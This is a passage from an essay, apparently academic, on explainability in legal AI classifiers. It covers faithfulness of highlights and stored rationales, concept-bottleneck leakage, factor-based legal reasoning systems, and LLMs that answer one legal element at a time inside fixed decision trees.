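In *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024) gave earlier evidence that these classifiers do not reason as lawyers do. They trained LegalBERT to decide, for each article of the convention, whether the applicant had claimed a violation and whether the court had agreed. The F1 score was 96 out of 100 for articles nobody had invoked and 78 for successful claims, but only 17 for rejected claims. Of the 842 rejected claims, the model identified 87 and treated 580 as if the applicant had never made them.

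A model can do well on successful claims just by recognising the topic of a case. In the training data that Santosh and colleagues describe, the court found a violation in 85 percent of the cases where applicants invoked the right to a fair trial. Predicting that a claim will fail requires more than recognising the topic, and this model had barely learned to predict failures.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also used two methods to score how much each paragraph mattered to the model, and compared the scores with the paragraphs the court cited in its ruling. The correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.094 in absolute value, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows a mismatch with the court's reasons, but the scoring methods, rather than the model, could explain some of it.

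In a further test, the researchers erased legal concepts from the model's internal representation and found no statistically significant loss of performance. This evidence is weaker because the largest drop in F1 was 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be substantial if it were real, and because they had been unable to detect many of the concepts in the representation before erasing them.

### A strange highlight as a warning

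A highlight can reveal that a model made a correct prediction for the wrong reason. If a classifier correctly predicts that an application will fail but highlights the word "represented", a lawyer will suspect that something is wrong. Santosh and colleagues identified misleading words partly by inspecting the words that most influenced their models' predictions.

Suppose the same classifier displayed a stored rationale, such as "The applicant did not first use the remedies available in the national courts." This is a common reason for inadmissibility, so it would often be correct. But a rationale written by an expert reads well however the model reached its decision, so the lawyer would lose the warning that the strange highlight gave.

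Highlights give this warning only if they are reasonably faithful, though, and if the reader notices that something is odd. A whole highlighted paragraph usually looks sensible even if the model used only one irrelevant word in it.

The main advantage of rationales is that they state a reason. In one case that Staliūnaitė and colleagues examined, a custody dispute, the model correctly predicted that the court would reject a complaint about an unfair trial. The paragraph that one method ranked highest described how a national court had dismissed the applicant's request because he had not submitted the required documents, which helps explain why the complaint failed. The next paragraph described another party's refusal to cooperate with supervised meetings, which could support the applicant. The highlights did not show which side either paragraph supported. A lawyer could check a rationale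 such as "The applicant contributed to the delay" against the facts and dispute it.

Santosh and colleagues also cite a small study in which users did not find highlights useful for predicting case outcomes. A system could show a stored rationale alongside the words that most affected the label, so that readers could see whether the two matched.

### Why the metrics do not carry over

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both assume that the explanation is part of the input, but a stored rationale is in the knowledge base, so there is nothing to delete from the clause. If researchers applied the comprehensiveness formula unchanged, "*x* without *r*" would equal *x*, and every rationale would score zero even if the model depended on it completely. They would have to delete the rationale from the knowledge base instead.

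Applying sufficiency unchanged would mean giving the classifier the rationale as if it were a contract clause. "The provider may terminate without notice" would probably get a high unfairness score because it sounds like an unfair clause. This would measure how the classifier scores the sentence as an input, not whether the copy in the knowledge base influenced the label of another clause.

Researchers could instead keep the clause and remove every rationale except the one displayed, but the clause would still reach the final classifier by the direct path. The two hypothetical models described earlier both gave a clause an output of 0.89, although only Model B relied on its memory. If the displayed rationale supplied nearly all of the memory's contribution, both models would still output about 0.89 with only that rationale in memory. Both would therefore get a near-perfect sufficiency score,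 even though Model A hardly used the rationale. Comparing this output with the output for an empty memory would reveal the difference, because the rationale adds 0.01 for Model A and 0.51 for Model B.

Another option is to blank out the clause and keep only the rationale. But in a memory network the clause also determines the slot weights, so researchers would have to save the original weights before removing it. The final classifier would then receive a combination of inputs unlike any in its training data, the same problem that arises when highlights are tested on cut-up documents.

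## Classifiers that can reach a label only through the stored reasons

A designer can remove the direct path from clause to label in CLAUDETTE's memory networks by calculating the label from the slot weights alone. The words of the clause then affect the label only by setting how strongly each rationale applies.

### A label from three weights

Suppose the memory holds three termination rationales, and a lawyer has assigned points to each. The classifier multiplies each slot weight by the rationale's points, adds up the results and labels the clause unfair if the total is above 2.5. A clause like Academia.edu's might get these weights:

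| Rationale | Points | Slot weight | Contribution | Total without this rationale | Label without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | Fair |
| No grounds | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | Unfair |
| Dormant accounts | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.9 | Unfair |

The total is 4.0, so the clause is unfair. Of the three rationales, only the no-notice one changes the label when deleted by itself. Anyone with the table can work this out without running the network. A user who sees that a clause does promise notice can also set the no-notice rationale's weight to zero and recalculate the label.

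Ruggeri and colleagues do not report testing a classifier of this kind on contracts. If their 2021 liability network had needed a weight of at least 0.5 on one stored reason to label a clause unfair, it would have missed more than 80 percent of the unfair clauses. Their strongly supervised DistilBERT would have missed few under the same rule, but they do not report how many fair clauses it would have flagged.

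### Selecting words before classifying them

An early design of this kind works with highlights instead of stored rationales. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first, the generator, reads the whole text and selects some of its words. The second, the encoder, receives only those words and predicts the label. Training minimises this cost:

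cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The two λ values control how strongly training favours short, connected highlights. The generator learns which words to select without annotations marking the right ones. On beer reviews, 96 percent of the words it selected to predict the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81 percent of the words chosen by attention weights. For palate, the shares were 80 and 65 percent.

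Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, found this joint training unstable. On sentences from film reviews, one version's macro-F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 across five random seeds. Their own method, FRESH, trains its parts separately. One model learns to classify full texts and scores each word's importance, for example by attention weight. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words, and a new classifier then learns from those words alone.

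The table gives macro-F1 for the best version of each method:

| Task | Share of text kept | Classifier with full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
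| Answers to reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost between 0.01 and 0.09 compared with a classifier that read everything. The largest loss was on single sentences, which average 17 words, so that keeping a fifth leaves only three or four. (The comparison slightly favours FRESH, which had four versions to choose from, while the older method had two.)

Jain and colleagues call FRESH's highlights faithful by construction, because the final classifier never receives any other text. This guarantees only that the classifier used no text outside the highlight. The component that selects the words has read the whole text, so its selection can itself carry information. For example, it could select "the" from every clause containing "sole discretion" and "a" from every other clause, and the classifier could learn to treat "the" as a sign of an unfair clause. The highlight would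 then be the only text the classifier used, but a reader could not learn from it why the clause got its label.

Joint training could reward a code like this, since a one-word highlight also keeps the length penalty low. The two models in FRESH cannot adapt to each other, but the first has learned to predict the label from the full text, so the words it ranks highly may still reflect a prediction it has already made. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not readily show why it selected a particular highlight or how the classifier used it.

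### Concepts between the input and the label

A stored rationale avoids part of this problem because its wording is fixed, and a reader can check whether it applies to the clause. A classifier that can reach a label only through stored rationales is a kind of concept bottleneck model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes such a model as two networks, one that scores how likely each concept on a fixed list is to be present and another that predicts the label from those scores. For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include black wings and medium size. The classifier with three termination rationales is a concept bottleneck that uses a points table instead of the second network.

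Users can correct a concept score and see whether the label improves. If correcting the scores makes no difference, the second network is not using the concepts as intended.

Most versions for text use a language model to generate the concepts. *ClinStructor* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which start from a few concepts, such as "service" or "food quality" for judging sentiment, and extract more from the texts they classify worst. Repeating this is expensive, and the tests covered only simple tasks with about 250 examples each. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the resulting lists can mix topics, such as "personal threats", with features of style, such as "irony or sarcasm", and proposes using plain adjectives to recognise hate speech. For a legal classifier, a lawyer would need to approve either kind of list.

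According to *CLMN* (2025), concept bottlenecks are often less accurate than the same models without the bottleneck. The loss can be large when the list of concepts leaves out something important. In Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment on identifying bird species, a model limited to 22 concepts had an accuracy of 47.6 percent. A model with 500 additional unlabelled values, which work much like a direct path to the label, reached 73.3 percent.

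### How a weight can carry more than its reason

Even without the direct path, the weights on the stated reasons can carry other information to the final classifier. For example, two clauses might both fail to promise notice, with no other rationale applying to either. The network gives the no-notice rationale a weight of 0.8 for the first clause and 0.9 for the second, because the second contains the words "sole discretion", which the network has learned to associate with unfairness. Multiplying these weights by the three points for missing notice gives totals of 2.4 and 2.7. If the threshold for unfairness lies between them, the classifier labels the first clause fair and the second unfair.

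The rationale displayed for the second clause is correct, and deleting it would change the label. But the two clauses have the same defect, and the phrase "sole discretion" made the difference between them. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c is the set of yes-or-no concept values, ĉ is the set of graded scores, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the label. Leakage is therefore the information about the label that the graded scores add to the yes-or-no values.

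Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with two concepts that should have been useless. They removed every four and five from a set of images of handwritten digits. One network scored how likely each remaining image was to be a four and how likely it was to be a five. A second network used only those two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. Since none of the images showed a four or a five, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

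The first network was trained without any information about odd and even digits, so training did not reward it for encoding that information in its scores. The scores still contained it because they depend on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "four" and "not four". Digits that look different lie at different distances, and the second network learned to use those differences.

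Another experiment used artificial data in which the label was positive if at least two of three independent facts were true, but gave the model concepts for only two of the facts. Those two facts determine the label when they agree; otherwise it depends on the third. Performance was measured as the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. The best possible result from correct yes-or-no values for the two facts is 0.875, but the model with graded scores reached 0.999. Its two scores must have carried information about the third fact, although neither was supposed to represent it.

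*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares a model's accuracy using its own concept scores with its accuracy using the correct values. If the model is less accurate with the correct values, its scores contained information other than the concepts they were meant to represent. This check would transfer easily to contracts. For a clause classifier, researchers could replace the slot weights with the experts' links, entering 1 for each linked rationale and 0 for the rest, and see whether accuracy falls.

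### Yes-or-no weights and the case for some leakage

The obvious remedy is to round each weight to 0 or 1 before calculating the label. Both clauses in the example about leakage would then score 3, and both would be classified as unfair. However, rounding makes a weight of 0.51 count as much as one of 0.99, and a small change in wording can determine whether a reason counts at all.

Rounding also does not fully stop leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect. CLAUDETTE's 28 termination rationales allow more than 268 million yes-or-no patterns, and a flexible final classifier could learn to treat some of them as a code. A points table in which every rationale can only add to the total leaves much less room for this.

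Other remedies for leakage did worse. Mahinpei and colleagues still found leakage when they trained the concept network separately, gave it a spare value for a missing concept, or forced the concept scores to be uncorrelated. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that replacing each score with a richer embedding, a common way to recover accuracy, tends to increase leakage.

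Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage because no list of concepts is complete in practice, so a strictly limited model will be inaccurate and its concepts still won't fully explain its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga instead trained the leaky bird model with an extra penalty for labels it got wrong when given the correct concepts. Its labels then improved when someone corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of its five most influential inputs for each species were also in the strictly limited model's top five, about the same overlap as between two strictly limited models. Without the penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

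This is a good argument against treating every direct path as a failure. It suggests that designers of a memory network could keep the path and train the network to respond when someone corrects its rationales. But comparing the five largest inputs doesn't show how much the 500 unlabelled values contribute together. These values raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so they must have determined many of the predictions. A user looking at one bird could not tell whether they had determined its label, and a consumer with one contract clause would have the same difficulty.

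### Factors in trade-secret and domain-name disputes

Research on legal reasoning was using a similar structure in the 1990s. The CATO system describes trade-secret disputes with 26 factors, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists the plaintiff's security measures as a factor favouring the plaintiff, and the possibility of learning the secret by reverse engineering as one favouring the defendant. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) formally defines a case as a pair (F, o), where F is the set of factors present and o is the winning side. Because some factors favour the plaintiff and others favour the defendant, they can explain either outcome, whereas CLAUDETTE's rationales can explain only unfairness.

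Lawyers originally had to identify the factors in each case by hand. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (Ashley and Brüninghaus, 2009) describes a program that finds the factors in a written description of the facts and uses them to predict the winner.

SCALE, a system for disputes over internet domain names, also works in two stages. Separate models first predict 46 factual features from the text, such as whether the domain name contains the complainant's whole trademark (Branting, 2020, *Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction*). A second stage then predicts the decision from these features. In the wider design, the features support legal conclusions, such as that the name is confusingly similar to the trademark, and explicit rules combine those conclusions.

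Labelling 46 features in thousands of decisions by hand would take too long. *Sentence Embeddings and High-speed Similarity Search for Fast Computer Assisted Annotation* (2021) describes how Branting's team annotated a small set of decisions, averaged the embeddings of passages with the same tag, and gave that tag to similar sentences elsewhere. This saves a lot of work but reintroduces the weaknesses of similarity search.

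Branting thinks the system's main benefit is explaining why a claim is likely to fail. It can list the facts that would establish confusing similarity and show that the complainant has asserted none of them.

Factors can still leave out too much about a case to predict its outcome well. *JusticeBot* (2023) reports that a machine-learning model had difficulty predicting the outcomes of new landlord-tenant cases from factors its researchers had annotated.

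### Language models that answer one legal question at a time

Two systems from 2026 use a language model to decide which legal elements are present, then a conventional program combines those answers into a verdict. In LEDGER, by contrast, the model reads the ordered rules and chooses the label itself.

von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested this on the German offence of incitement to hatred. The language model answers yes or no to questions about each element of the offence, with guidance drawn from commentaries and judgments. A fixed tree then requires an attack (incitement or a call for violent or arbitrary measures), a protected target, and suitability to disturb the public peace. One example is a post calling for Germans to be "wiped out and replaced". von Cossel concludes that it meets the first two conditions but not the third, because Germans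 are the majority in Germany. A lawyer who disagrees knows exactly which answer to dispute.

The comparison gave the same models the legal definitions and the logic as ordinary instructions but let them decide the verdict. The test used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed:

| Model | Precision with tree | Recall with tree | Precision with instructions only | Recall with instructions only |
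|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Here the restriction mostly improved classification. F1, calculated from these figures, rises for five of the six models, including from 0.57 to 0.87 for Mistral Large. Without the restriction, the models flagged many posts that were offensive but not punishable under this provision. Most models flagged Holocaust denial, for example, which a different subsection covers. The tree has no branch for general offensiveness, so offensiveness could affect the verdict only by influencing an answer about one of the elements.

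The tree's weakness is that one wrong "no" on a required element is enough to make it miss a punishable post. If a model judged each of three required elements correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, it would get all three right only 86 percent of the time. GPT-5 mini answered "no" so readily that it found 14 percent of the punishable posts. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, GPT-4o's precision with the tree fell to 0.62, still above the 0.29 it reached without the tree, but only nine of those posts were punishable. Von Cossel is also affiliated with the Rulemapping Group, and the experiments used a commercial version of the method, so an independent replication would be useful. Building and refining the tree took a legal researcher seven to eight hours.

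*Machina Pauliana* (Boven, Behnke and Graus, 2026) applies a similar design to a Dutch rule that allows an insolvency practitioner to undo transactions that harmed creditors. For example, a director might sell the company car to himself months before bankruptcy and deduct the price from a loan he says he made to the company. Language models determine the facts and answer questions such as whether the act was voluntary and whether the parties should have known it would harm creditors. A program written from the statute then calculates the verdict.

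On ten cases, mostly hard ones from a law journal, each of the three models tested reached six or seven correct verdicts. They did much worse on questions about what the parties knew, with F1 scores between 0.10 and 0.25, so some correct verdicts may be based on wrong answers. Boven and colleagues do not compare the system with the same models deciding cases directly, so it is unknown whether the restriction helps or hurts.

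### From the text to the reason

In all these designs, a reader can see that the verdict followed from an answer such as "the act was voluntary", but not what produced that answer.

Boven and colleagues' system tries to fill this gap by retrieving earlier judgments and having the model explain each answer. But the original problem returns at an earlier step, because the model may not rely on the retrieved judgments to reach its answer. Each model's number of correct verdicts varied by at most one whether it received zero, five or ten judgments. In one case, GPT-5.5 found a payment voluntary with or without the judgments, which mainly added a citation to its explanation.

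The explanations can also contradict the calculation. In another case, Mistral's model wrote that a 2005 transaction fell within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have created a presumption that the parties knew of the harm. The program compared the dates and correctly rejected the presumption, but the explanation still relied on it. A user who read only the explanation would have misunderstood how the system reached its verdict.

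Zhang and Ashley looked for the 26 trade-secret factors inside three small language models. They generated short passages that each expressed a factor and trained a simple classifier to detect it from the model's internal activations. The classifier separated passages with and without each factor almost perfectly. But a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs did nearly as well, so the result cannot show whether the models represent the legal idea or just the vocabulary that usually expresses it.

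They also searched for the single internal feature that best indicated each factor. CATO has separate factors for information that could be learned by reverse engineering and information that the defendant did reverse-engineer. In the smallest model, the same feature was best for both factors, which suggests that it responds to any mention of reverse engineering. In a larger model from the same family, each factor had a different best feature.

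Researchers could test this step with pairs of texts that share most of their wording but differ in a legally relevant fact. One contract clause might let a company close accounts "at its sole discretion, without notice" and the other "at its sole discretion, after sixty days' notice". If the network gives the no-notice rationale a high weight for both, it is responding to the phrase they share, and removing the direct path from text to label has not made the displayed reason more accurate.
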